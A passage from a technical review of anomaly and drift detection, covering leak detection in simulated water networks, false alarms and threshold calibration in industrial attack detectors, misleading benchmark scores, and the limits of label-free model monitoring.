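If 50% of a gauge's readings are below 50 metres in the first week and 60% in the second, D is at least 0.10. If the 672 readings in each week were independent, D would exceed 0.074 by chance only 5% of the time. Readings 15 minutes apart are not independent, so a real monitor needs a higher threshold. The test also misses changes in the relation between gauges if each gauge's distribution stays the same.

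Maximum mean discrepancy compares all 29 gauges at once. It uses a similarity k, which is typically 1 for two identical sets of readings and close to 0 for very different ones. With x and x′ from the first window and y and y′ from the second, it is

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

If nothing has changed, readings from different weeks are as similar as readings from the same week, and the result is close to zero.

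D3 trains a classifier to tell which window a set of readings came from. If the classifier does better than chance on readings it was not trained on, the windows differ. Vaquet and colleagues tried D3 with several classifiers, including a linear one that decides using a weighted sum of the 29 pressures.

When the boundary between the two windows fell at the start of the leak, these detectors did much better than any of the residual scores. D3 reliably detected even 7 mm leaks, but the other two tests were weaker on small leaks. A fourth detector, DAWIDD, tests whether the data in one long block depend on time. It did worse, which Vaquet and colleagues expected because it doesn't benefit from matching the windows to the weekly cycle.

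That matching was essential because water pressure follows daily and weekly cycles. A one-day window produces an alarm every weekend, when a Saturday follows a Friday. With windows of two weeks or more, the seasonal change in demand had a larger effect than the leak. Windows slightly shorter than a week made the score oscillate. Windows of exactly one week contain each day of the week once and are short enough for seasonal change to matter little. Vaquet and colleagues also tried subtracting an average week from the data, but this worked less well and requires leak-free historical data.

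An operator does not know when a leak will start, so the boundary between the two windows will usually not match the start of the leak. If the boundary falls four days before the leak, the second window contains four normal days and three with the leak. The scores in this case were still better than the best residual-based ones, and most detectors did reasonably well on all but the smallest leaks. With only one day of leak in the window, linear D3 still gave reasonable scores for large leaks, but it needed about five days for 7 mm leaks.

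The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also roughly locates the leak, because the gauge with the smallest p-value tends to be near it. On average, only 0.4 other gauges were closer than this gauge to a 19 mm leak, while 3.3 were closer to a 7 mm leak.

Comparing consecutive weeks has a drawback that this experiment did not measure. Two weeks after a leak starts, both windows contain it, and the difference disappears. A slowly growing leak may never cause a large difference between one week and the next. An operator could keep an old week as a fixed reference, but then seasonal change would affect the comparison again.

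### How much of the gap comes from pooling

The residual scores had to separate leaks from normal operation using a single moment, while the distribution tests used whole weeks of data. To see how much this can matter, suppose a leak shifts the residual of one virtual sensor by 0.3 of its normal standard deviation, and that the errors are Gaussian. The ROC-AUC then depends heavily on how the monitor uses the residuals:

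| Score | One reading | Weekly average, independent errors | Weekly average, errors that last six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared residual | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Residual with its sign | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Vaquet and colleagues scored each reading separately by its squared error, the weakest combination in the table. Squaring discards the direction of the error, although a leak pushes a given residual in the same direction at every reading. Averaging over a week helps less when errors persist, because the week then contains fewer independent errors (28 in the last column instead of 672).

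A ROC-AUC near 0.5 for single readings is therefore weak evidence that a model generalises too well, because a leak may still shift a virtual sensor's residuals slightly, and averaging many readings can be enough to detect that shift. Averaging would not help if the virtual sensor predicted the leaking network as accurately as the healthy one.

The two kinds of detector also differ in ways other than pooling. The virtual sensors were trained on one fortnight and then had to cover a whole year, so seasonal changes could raise their errors even without a leak, whereas the distribution tests compared neighbouring weeks. D3 also trains on readings from the leak, while a virtual sensor's weights are fixed beforehand. D3 can therefore find whichever combination of gauges changed most, even if the change is a fall in pressure across all of them. A fairer comparison would test the virtual sensors'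 signed residuals from one week against those from the week before, but Vaquet and colleagues did not run it.

### Leak detection as a competition

BattLeDIM, the Battle of the Leakage Detection and Isolation Methods, provides evidence about residuals that monitors track over time. In 2020, its 18 teams received simulated data for 2018 and 2019 from all of L-Town, including readings from 33 pressure gauges, three flow meters and 82 water meters in one district. They had to find 23 leaks active in 2019, four of which had started in 2018. An alarm counted as correct only if the team raised it while the leak was active and identified a pipe within 300 metres of the leak.

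The team with the most correct alarms found 15 of the 23 leaks, and the median team found six. The two best teams had no more than four false alarms each, while another team found ten leaks but raised 210 false alarms. These numbers understate how well the methods detected leaks, because an alarm for a real leak counted as false if it gave the wrong location. Most of the top teams calculated residuals from a calibrated hydraulic model, which simulates the physics of the pipes, and many then applied a method for detecting changes over time.

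*Pressure-Leak Duality for Leak Detection and Localization in Water Distribution Systems* (Steffelbauer, Deuerlein and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that found 15 leaks. The method attaches an imaginary reservoir to the model at each gauge and sets its level to the measured pressure. If the model matches the real network, almost no water flows between the reservoir and the pipes. A leak lowers the measured pressure, so water flows out of the model into the reservoir. This turns a small difference in pressure into a flow that is much easier to see, and the total flow gives a first estimate of the leak's size. The team then used CUSUM (the cumulative sum described earlier) and other tests to find when the leak began. The method needs a good model of demand, which the team built using water meters that few real households have.

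### Small leaks in accumulated residuals

A closer comparison with the virtual sensors comes from Daniel, Pesantez and colleagues (2022), in *A Sequential Pressure-Based Algorithm for Data-Driven Leakage Identification and Model-Based Localization*. They predict the pressure at one gauge from the pressure at another:

Pᵢ = a + b · Pⱼ + known irregular flows

The linear form comes from physics. Pressure losses grow with the square of the flow, so if demand rises and falls together across the network, the losses at the two gauges stay proportional. A leak near gauge j lowers the pressure there more than elsewhere, so the predictions made from its reading are too low for the other gauges, and their residuals are all positive. CUSUM adds up these signed residuals.

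This method, an improved version of one entered in the competition, raised an alarm for all 19 leaks that started in 2019. It detected eight of the nine sudden leaks within two hours. One of those eight had a flow of about 5.5 cubic metres an hour, roughly that of an 11 mm hole. In the other study, leaks of that size were barely detectable from single errors.

The ten leaks that grew gradually took 20 days on average to detect. The volumes lost by then fit a flow that increased with the square of time. On that basis, nine of the ten were leaking between 0.6 and 2.9 cubic metres an hour when the alarm came, and six of those nine were smaller than a 7 mm leak. The tenth had lost only 0.3 cubic metres in 44 hours, so its alarm may have had another cause and coincided with the leak by chance.

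Long accumulation was probably not the main reason for this success. In most of the network, the monitor subtracted two standard deviations from each residual before adding it to the sum, and the alarm threshold was three standard deviations. A lasting shift of 0.3 standard deviations would almost never trigger the alarm, while a shift of three would trigger it within about four readings. The leaks must therefore have produced residuals that were large compared with normal errors. In the district with irregular demand, Daniel and colleagues subtracted only half a standard deviation and set the threshold at 300, and a sudden leak of about 5.2 cubic metres an hour took almost five days to detect.

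Daniel and colleagues also had advantages that an operator would not have. They chose the training period by hand and picked, for each leak, the combination of gauges that showed it most clearly. With 33 gauges, there are 1,056 ways to predict one from another. They then ran CUSUM on series that each contained a known leak. Their results are good evidence that linear residuals can contain enough information to detect small leaks, but they don't measure how many false alarms a live monitor would raise.

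Melnikov, Dorofieiev and colleagues (2025) show in *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* that readings from a single moment can be enough to detect a leak under favourable conditions. They compare all the readings with their normal means for that time of the week and combine the differences into one score, using the covariance between gauges. In one experiment, they simulated leaks throughout the largest district and used only the readings from midnight on a Monday. The score detected considerably smaller leaks than checking each gauge separately. Leaks of at least 1.6 cubic metres an hour, a flow that a hole less than 7 mm wide can produce, almost always pushed several gauges out of their normal range.

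But that experiment made normal operation unusually predictable. Melnikov and colleagues varied the demand at every node with a standard deviation of 10%. If the variations are independent and about 660 nodes have similar demand, the variations nearly cancel, and total demand varies by only about 0.4%. At the average inflow, that is 0.7 cubic metres an hour, less than half the flow from a leak of 1.6 cubic metres an hour. In a real town, a hot evening raises demand in most households at once, so those variations don't cancel.

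Whether a linear virtual sensor detects a small leak depends on the normal variation, the choice of gauges and how the monitor scores the residuals. These results do not support the idea that such sensors inherently generalise too well to detect small leaks. Pooling probably explains a good part of the gap for virtual sensors, but it would help the forecasters little because their inputs soon include the leak's effects.

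### What the simulations leave untested

The competition's gauges had no errors or delays, and their readings were accurate to the nearest centimetre of pressure. Melnikov and colleagues found that even a two-centimetre error at one gauge raised their score about as much as a nearby leak of 1.9 cubic metres an hour. They could still tell the two apart because the error's score came mostly from the faulty gauge, while the leak affected several gauges. But a monitor sensitive enough to detect small leaks would need very reliable gauges.

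Demand in L-Town is also more regular than in most towns. It follows a weekly pattern with a seasonal trend and random variation, but according to Vrachimis and colleagues it does not change significantly on public holidays or other special days. This regularity favours windows of exactly one week. A holiday or a heat wave can make two neighbouring weeks differ without any leak, and D3 cannot distinguish such a difference from one caused by a leak.

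Vaquet and colleagues had a full year of leak-free data to compare against, which a water company may never have. In the competition data, the first leak began in the second week of 2018 and stayed open until the end of 2019. Melnikov and colleagues detected it promptly, in the district with irregular demand, but their alarm then stayed on for almost two years and hid the leaks that followed. They detected later ones by retraining with the first leak included in the normal reference, and they report that searching for sudden changes in the score can also find them.

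Overlapping leaks also make it harder to compare methods. *Factor Graph Optimization for Leak Localization in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) uses only the 2018 data because the many simultaneous leaks in 2019 could obscure the results. The competition's results also cannot settle the question for the smallest leaks, because its organisers made every leak eventually reach at least 2.5% of the inflow, almost twice the flow of a 7 mm hole. Leaks were smaller than this only in the early stages of growth.

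Some later work combines the two approaches. *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) trains an autoencoder and finds leaks by comparing its codes for a reference window and a recent one, rather than by using its reconstruction error. It applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each number in the code and also measures the distance between the windows. The method can therefore detect a leak that the autoencoder reconstructs well, provided that the leak changes the code. After an alarm, the method retrains the autoencoder on recent data, so the leak becomes part of what it treats as normal.

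Tests on real networks are harder to arrange because a company rarely knows exactly when a leak began. *Challenges, Methods, Data* (2024), a survey of machine learning for water networks, notes that researchers often test leak detectors on very small networks with highly simplified demand. *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* (2026) uses a register of leaks from a network it calls City D, but still simulates how each leak would have changed the flows and pressures. The study chose positions for 23 gauges to cover as many simulated leaks as possible. With a detection limit of 0.45 metres of pressure, more than 20 times the two-centimetre error in L-Town, those gauges covered only 34.7% of the leaks.

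## Why normal operation sets off alarms

Normal readings score above the threshold either because normal operation has changed since the training period or because the threshold was too low to begin with.

New operating modes are the most obvious change. If an operator runs a pump at a speed that never occurred in training, the predictor has to extrapolate, and the residual may be large even though the pump is fine. Rare events, such as a yearly tank cleaning, have the same effect. Zohrevand and Glässer point out in *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (2019) that a predictor can miss a rare periodic pattern and then make a large error whenever it recurs.

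In *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) looked for such changes between the normal days and the days with attacks in SWaT, the water-treatment dataset. They measured the area between each feature's cumulative distribution curves in the two periods. Many features differed so much that they "would create a lot of false positive alarms", so the researchers left them out of the model. Some of the difference may come from the attacks. After an attack meant to empty a tank, the plant took a long time to return to its usual cycle, so readings labelled "normal" were still unusual.

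In BATADAL, a simulated water network, nearly all features had matching distributions. A tank that should have been overflowing after an attack immediately returned to its regular cycle. Tests on simulated data, including L-Town, may therefore understate false alarms.

Noise can also vary with load. Suppose a gauge's residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres at night and 0.3 during the day, each for half the time. The overall standard deviation is 0.22, so a three-sigma threshold is 0.67 metres. About 2.5% of daytime readings exceed it, nine times the nominal 0.27%. At night this threshold causes almost no false alarms, but it also misses a half-metre drop, which is five night-time standard deviations. Separate thresholds for day and night would solve both problems.

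Thresholds set on training residuals are usually too low, because training picks the weights that make those residuals small. For least squares with k weights, n independent training readings and noise variance σ², the average squared residual is

σ²(1 − k/n) on the training readings

σ²(1 + k/n) on new readings at the same inputs

A linear virtual sensor for L-Town with 28 inputs and a constant has 29 coefficients. If an engineer trains it on one day of 96 readings, its residuals on new data are typically 1.37 times as large as those in training. A three-sigma threshold set from the training residuals therefore flags 2.8% of normal readings instead of 0.27%. With two weeks of training readings, it flags 0.33%. The gap between training and new residuals can be much larger for a neural network with more weights than readings, so it is safer to set the threshold on normal data that the model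 has not seen.

### Residual energy with an outdated reference

Shi and colleagues use the score e described earlier, half the squared Mahalanobis distance, to check whether the normal reference still fits. They call it covariance-normalised residual energy. If the reference is right, e averages p/2 in normal operation, where p is the number of residuals.

Suppose two neighbouring gauges have Gaussian residuals with a correlation of 0.9. Their average energy is 1, and 1% of normal readings have an energy above 4.6. If one gauge ages and reads one standard deviation too high, the average energy rises to 3.6 and 29% of readings exceed 4.6. A monitor that watched only that gauge, also set to flag 1% of normal readings, would flag about 6%. If both gauges read one standard deviation too high, only 4% of readings would exceed 4.6. The energy is very sensitive to a change in the relation between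 the gauges, and it responds in the same way whether a leak or an ageing gauge caused the change.

### Five detectors on three industrial datasets

Shi and colleagues computed this energy for five detectors. GDN forecasts each sensor using a learned graph of related sensors, TranAD reconstructs readings with a transformer, and FuSAGNet combines forecasting and reconstruction. NSIBF pairs a neural model of the plant with a Bayesian filter, and GeCo automatically derives a process model from normal operation. They used data from the SWaT testbed, the WADI water-distribution testbed, and HAI, a partly simulated industrial testbed.

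Each threshold was the 99th percentile of the energies in the normal training data, so each detector should have flagged about 1% of normal readings. On SWaT, four of the detectors flagged 78% to 80% of normal readings, and GeCo flagged 1.3%. The study does not identify the physical cause, but Kravchik and Shabtai's comparison suggests that the plant ran differently in the test period. GeCo's result shows that the number of false alarms also depends on the detector.

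Shi and colleagues then tried two repairs. One kept the old reference but moved the threshold to the 99th percentile of the energies in a recent 12-hour window. The other also recalculated the reference every hour from such a window, with pauses when alarms were frequent. The table gives the share of attack readings detected on SWaT and, after the slash, the share of normal readings flagged:

| Detector | Training threshold | Recent threshold | Recent threshold and reference |
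|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93% / 80% | 16% / 10% | 35% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 95% / 79% | 20% / 2.0% | 71% / 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93% / 78% | 1% / 2.2% | 7% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94% / 80% | 71% / 3.3% | 40% / 4.7% |
| GeCo | 69% / 1.3% | 16% / 0.7% | 5% / 1.2% |

NSIBF's main problem was its threshold. FuSAGNet needed both a new threshold and a new reference. Neither change made TranAD useful, and both ruined GeCo, which had worked well without them.

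### Deciding when to update

Shi and colleagues propose a screen for deciding which references to update, and it needs no attack labels. It takes the median energy in each hour, divides it by p/2, and then takes the median over all the hours, so that short spikes have little influence. The operator keeps the reference if the result is below 3 and considers updating it if the result is above 10. The screen gives no recommendation in between. On SWaT, the result was 0.18 for GeCo and 8,710 for GDN.

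Seven of the fifteen pairs of detector and dataset had values above 10. Updating raised the ROC-AUC for four of them and slightly lowered it for the other three. The remaining eight had values below 3, and updating made every one of them worse. The mean ROC-AUC was:

| Policy | All 15 pairs | 12 pairs without GDN |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.751 | 0.759 |
| Always update | 0.759 | 0.747 |
| Update where the screen advises it | 0.809 | 0.805 |

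The last column is the fairer test, because the researchers chose the limits of 3 and 10 using GDN.

Updating can also train the monitor to treat an attack as normal. One SWaT attack lasted about ten hours and accounts for roughly 70% of the attack readings in the evaluation. During such an attack, a 12-hour window gradually fills with attack readings, as a forecaster's input window does. With plain hourly updates, GDN's ROC-AUC fell from 0.814 to 0.771 and FuSAGNet's from 0.848 to 0.709.

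To prevent this, the monitor skips an update if more than 20% of the previous hour's readings exceed a high recent threshold. With these pauses, GDN recovered to 0.802 and FuSAGNet reached 0.920, but TranAD stayed at 0.391. Updates resume after at most 24 skipped hours, so readings from an attack that lasted for days would eventually enter the reference.

The screen is not yet ready for live use. It was calculated from complete recordings, and a long attack can raise its value even when normal operation hasn't changed. It also worked poorly on NoBOOM, a dataset that includes short recordings from a batch distillation plant. Of the 17 recordings with values above 10, updating improved results on five, worsened them on eight and hardly changed them on four. That test used a ten-minute window instead of 12 hours, so either the batches or the shorter window could explain the poor results.

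### A better predictor with more false alarms

A more accurate predictor might seem to be another solution. Shi and colleagues added an adapter, a small trainable module, to GDN and trained it on normal HAI data while the rest of the network stayed frozen. The squared error on normal data fell by 27.3%. They measured detection by average precision, which summarises the share of flagged readings that belong to attacks as the threshold falls:

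| Model and reference | Average precision | Attack readings detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original GDN | 0.573 | 67% |
| Adapter, reference refitted to its own residuals | 0.452 | 50% |
| Adapter, original model's reference | 0.593 | 72% |

Whether the same adapter is better or worse than the original model depends on which residuals define normal. Refitting the reference can do harm. Suppose an adapter halves a residual's standard deviation in the training data, but new operating conditions still shift that residual by 0.2 metres. Under the refitted reference, the shift is twice as many standard deviations as before and adds four times as much energy.

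Something similar may have happened on HAI. With the refitted reference, the 99th percentile of normal energy rose by a factor of about 9 to 12 in one test recording, but by a factor of less than 1.7 in three of the other four. With thresholds set to flag 0.5% of normal development data, the original model flagged 2.19% of normal test readings and the adapter flagged 3.75%.

Even the original model's 2.19% is more than four times the intended rate. On the same residuals, a simpler rule that scales each sensor separately and takes the largest smoothed value flagged 0.51%. But it ranked attacks less well (ROC-AUC of 0.842, compared with 0.890) and detected fewer attack readings (38.4%, compared with 72.1%). So a score can rank anomalies better and still have a less reliable threshold.

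### From percentages to alarms per day

If a monitor separately tests each of the 2,784 daily residuals from L-Town's 29 sensors, a false alarm rate of 0.5% means about 14 false alarms a day, and a rate of 2.19% means about 61. Combining all the sensors into one score leaves 96 checks a day, so 2.19% means about two false alarms. More frequent readings mean more false alarms at the same rate. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a rate of only 0.1%, but with a reading every ten seconds, this still means a false alarm about every three hours.

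The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how rare anomalies are. In the HAI test, where 2.3% of readings belonged to attacks, 44% of the readings flagged by the energy score were correct, compared with 64% for the simpler rule. If one reading in a thousand were anomalous, those shares would fall to 3% and 7%. Overlooking the rarity of anomalies is known as the base-rate fallacy. Zohrevand and Glässer warn that many unimportant alarms make administrators more likely to ignore later ones.

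With n independent checks that each have a false alarm probability α, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. For a three-sigma threshold and 2,784 checks a day, that is 99.9%. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of checks. Keeping that chance to 5% a day limits each check's false alarm probability to 0.0018%, which raises a Gaussian threshold from 3 standard deviations to about 4.3. A leak that shifts a residual by 3 standard deviations would then cross the threshold in 10% of readings instead of 50%.

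An operator who can tolerate some false alarms may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) presents rules for doing this. The rules are meant to keep detecting anomalies even when anomalies are extremely rare and each test statistic depends on earlier ones.

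Correlation between residuals does not change the average number of false alarms, but it bunches them. An average of 14 a day could mean 98 on one hot day and none for the rest of the week. Correlation also makes thresholds unreliable for scores that pool many readings. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calibrated detectors to a 5% false alarm rate on shuffled data. On two streams in their original order, the rate was 68% to 99%. Dependence between successive readings and real drift in the streams both contributed to the increase. Calibrating on data in the original order removed the false alarms but left the detectors with almost no power to find faults.

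### Thirty days without drift

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms in simulated continuous monitoring. The data were census records with 14 features, and each day's batch was a random sample from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false. The table gives the number of days with an alarm out of 30, averaged over five runs:

| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 150 | 200 |
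|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Classifier that separates old and new data | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The population stability index, which is common in credit scoring, divides a feature into bins and adds up (a − b) · ln(a/b), where a and b are the shares of new and reference records in each bin. Singh used ten bins and the standard threshold of 0.2. With n new records and a large reference sample, chance alone gives an average index of about 9/n, or 0.18 for 50 records. With 14 features, at least one will then almost always exceed 0.2. For 150 records the average is only 0.06, so this does not explain the 12 days with alarms at that sample size. Bins with very few records may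 have contributed.

The low numbers for the other detectors are harder to interpret. At the 5% level, a single test should raise a false alarm on an average of 1.5 days out of 30, and 14 independent tests should raise at least one on about 15 days. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it, so the software may already have been applying the correction to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

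Maximum mean discrepancy raised few false alarms but detected none of the drifts that Singh added, not even a 20-year increase in age. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the age increase on 90% of days. These results come from random batches, which have no weekly cycles or seasons, so a live system would probably raise more false alarms.

### Adaptive thresholds and conformal calibration

A detector that adapts to recent scores can keep its false alarm rate near the intended level when normal operation drifts. Garg and colleagues found that scoring rules that adapted to the test data did better overall than fixed ones, and that the choice of rule often mattered more than the choice of model.

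Shi and colleagues replaced each energy with its percentile in the preceding 12-hour window, and the results depended heavily on how long the anomalies lasted. For the three WADI detectors with outdated references, this achieved 80% to 91% of the gain from updating the reference. On SWaT, it lowered the ROC-AUC of GDN, FuSAGNet and TranAD by about 0.2, because the window came to include data from the ten-hour attack.

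Conformal calibration keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α for any distribution of scores, provided that a new normal score is exchangeable with n earlier ones. Exchangeable means that reordering the scores does not change their joint probability. The threshold is the earlier score with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest. Without ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. For 999 earlier scores and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th score.

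The amount of calibration data limits how small α can be. Even if the threshold is the largest of n scores, the expected false alarm rate is still 1/(n + 1). *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) shows the effect on an intrusion detector that uses this threshold. When the threshold was calibrated on only a sample of the validation data, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the model and the test scores stayed the same.

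The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples, so an individual threshold can have a higher false alarm rate. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) notes that 150 normal images cannot give 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 1%. Even a threshold set at the largest of 150 independent scores has only a 78% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰) of lying above the true 99th percentile. Reaching 95% takes 299 images.

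Exchangeability is the main difficulty in a plant, because this week's residuals may not resemble last month's. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, apply a bound that allows for this:

P(false alarm) ≤ α + Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of earlier score i, between 0 and 1, and dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence changes when the new score swaps places with score i. If the scores are exchangeable, every dᵢ is 0. If every dᵢ is 0.2 and every weight is 1, the actual rate could be as high as about 20% when the nominal rate is 0.5%.

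Reducing the weight of dissimilar scores tightens the bound but leaves less data. The lowest usable false alarm rate becomes 1/(1 + Σᵢ wᵢ). If each score has 0.99 times the weight of the next more recent one, the weights sum to at most 100, and the rate cannot go below about 1%. Martinez Gil and colleagues learn the weights from past errors so that alarms occur as often as intended. Those errors should ideally come from normal operation, so a long fault could distort this calibration too.

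Calibration can keep the false alarm rate close to its target. *RankShift* (2026) aimed for 5% on three sets of computer logs and got 3.8% to 4.6%, averaged over random partitions of the data. Exchangeability is probably more plausible across random partitions than across successive months. On one of the three sets, Thunderbird, the method detected only 21% of anomalies at the 5% target, despite a ROC-AUC of 0.983.

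*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes conformal martingales for continuous monitoring, which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Each reading gets a p-value, roughly the share of normal scores at least as high as its own. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that the p-values are not evenly spread between 0 and 1. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the bets are fair and an alarm set at 100 units has at most a 1% chance of ever going off. Seasonal changes in a town's demand can violate this assumption, so the alarm could go off without a leak.

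### How published scores hide false alarms

Many published results use point adjustment, which counts every reading in an anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any one of them. The rationale is that one alarm is enough to alert an engineer. Each false alarm still counts as a single reading.

If anomalies make up 12% of a recording, in stretches of 500 readings, a detector that flags 1% of all readings at random will hit at least one reading in 99.3% of the stretches. Point adjustment then counts every reading in those stretches as detected, which raises recall from 1% to 99.3%, precision from 12% to 93% and F1 from 0.02 to 0.96. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) shows in theory and in experiments that random scores can match leading methods this way. Garg and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.96 for a random detector on one real dataset.

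Point adjustment inflates precision without removing any false alarms, so high precision doesn't mean that false alarms are rare. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises the precision of the same predictions from 0.75 to 0.92 and their F1 from 0.32 to 0.85. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) describes a detector that finds one long anomaly and raises two false alarms, yet has a precision of up to 0.8. Its precision would be one third if each alarm counted once.

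Moon and colleagues found a more extreme case in ThreaTrace, which looks for attacks in records of how a computer's processes and files interact. Only seven of its 994 alarms were on its own list of attack targets, a precision of 0.7%. The published scoring method also gives credit for items within two steps of an alarm, which raises the precision to 93.8%.

Choosing thresholds on test data also hides false alarms. Researchers try a range of thresholds on the labelled test data and report the best F1, which Lyu (2026) calls the standard protocol in *Did We Actually Fix It?*. On SWaT, NSIBF flagged 80% of normal readings with its training threshold, but its ROC-AUC was 0.836, so a threshold chosen on the test data could hide this failure. Moon and colleagues found that four of nine released intrusion detectors used test labels to select a model or threshold. In one set of experiments, selecting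 models without those labels lowered a precision-based score by 0.16 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Zhong and colleagues strongly advise against point-adjusted F1, though *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports it alongside other measures. Lyu tested the newer measures on the 250 series of the UCR archive. The table gives the share of series on which the best of several random attempts reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score:

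| Measure | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 41 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 (credit for alarms near an anomaly) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

VUS-ROC extends ROC-AUC to give some credit for near misses. Each series has only one anomaly, so a random detector's ROC-AUC varies widely, and the best of many attempts can look good. On precision-based measures, a random detector's score stays close to the share of anomalous readings, typically 0.34% in this archive. Lyu recommends precision-based measures and asks researchers to report a single run or disclose how many they tried.

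A detector with the same recall and false alarm rate will have lower precision in a plant where anomalies are rarer than in the benchmark. For example, a detector with 90% precision on SWaT, where about 12% of test readings are anomalous, would have about 6% precision in a plant where only one reading in a thousand is anomalous.

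## Telling harmful change from harmless change without labels

For many deployed models, the true outcomes, or labels, arrive late. A bank learns whether a card payment was fraudulent only days or weeks later, once customers report charges they did not make (Solozobov, 2026, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*). In consumer credit the wait is 12 to 36 months, according to a companion study, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026). Until the labels arrive, operators cannot calculate the model's loss, so they look for signs of trouble in its inputs, predictions and activations.

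### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose a classifier predicts from a pump's vibration and temperature whether its bearing is worn, and engineers learn the answer only when they open the pump at its yearly service. If the manufacturer changes the bearings, the classifier could go from being right about every pump to being wrong about every pump, even though the pumps vibrate and heat up exactly as before.

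The inputs have the same distribution in both worlds. So do the predictions, confidence levels and activations, because the classifier calculates them all from the inputs. For any monitor that uses only these quantities,

P(alarm in the first world) = P(alarm in the second world)

A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate in the first world therefore has a 5% chance of detecting the failure in the second, which is no better than raising alarms at random. Neither more data nor labels from before the change would help, because both worlds have the same past. The argument also holds if only a tenth of the labels change.

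The same limit applies even when the inputs do change. If the company buys new pumps that run hotter, the classifier may be right or wrong about them, and the readings are the same either way. A monitor can detect that the pumps are hotter, but to tell whether the change is harmful, it needs either an assumption about how labels depend on inputs or some information about the true outcomes.

### Fraud and credit records

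Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, adding artificial drift and simulating label delays of 30 to 180 days. A monitor that combined several signals detected the drift in every monitoring window when the inputs changed, whether or not the labels also changed. When only the labels changed, it never detected the drift.

The companion study used 1.37 million loans from 11 years and monitored the inputs, the credit scores, and the entropy and confidence of the predictions. When only the labels changed, none of these measures changed at all in any window, which was guaranteed because none of them uses the labels. The result does not show how often real fraud or defaults change in this way, but Solozobov points out that fraudsters have a reason to keep their transactions looking legitimate.

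The perfect detection rate for changed inputs is also of limited use. In the credit study, Solozobov altered the inputs in the same way whether or not the labels changed, so the monitors could not distinguish the two cases. Ordinary changes in lending over the years also pushed the combined score to its maximum in later windows.

### Harmless changes in a wireless channel

Monitors that respond to any unfamiliar input can raise many unnecessary alarms. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) measured this in simulations of a mobile network. A base station has to estimate the channel, or how the surroundings distort a phone's signal. The phone sends pilots, which are symbols the base station already has on record. The base station compares the received pilots with the originals to get noisy readings of the channel at a few points,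 and a neural network estimates the rest.

The researchers set three monitors to a 5% false alarm rate on one familiar type of channel and then tried them on others. They called a condition harmful if the network's squared error was at least 1.5 times its level on the familiar channel, and harmless if it was at most 1.2 times that level:

| Monitor | Alarms in harmful windows | Alarms in harmless windows |
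|---|---|---|
| Estimated error | 82% | 9% |
| Activation drift | 58% | 34% |
| Input drift | 38% | 31% |

Activation drift flagged 59% of windows from a type of channel absent from the training data, although the network's error there was only 0.99 to 1.09 times normal. It also failed to flag the damage a fast-moving phone caused on a familiar type of channel. Input drift flagged 43% of windows from another harmless channel but only 13% from one where the error had risen severely.

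Averaging over five windows improved the error monitor, which then raised alarms in 96% of harmful windows and 8% of harmless ones. For the other two monitors, averaging increased the alarm rate in harmless windows to 60% and 53%, because more data make any difference in the inputs easier to detect, including harmless ones.

The error monitor did better because it had access to noisy labels. It withheld a quarter of the pilots from the network and had the network predict them from the rest. Let h be the true channel at a withheld pilot, ĥ the prediction, and h + n the noisy reading, where the noise n has variance σ². Then

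E|ĥ − (h + n)|² = E|ĥ − h|² + σ²

The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero and is independent of a prediction made without that pilot. Subtracting an estimate of σ² leaves the network's squared error. If the two worlds differed in their true channels, the withheld pilots would differ too, so the argument does not apply. The monitor is label-free only in that it requires no noise-free measurement of the channel.

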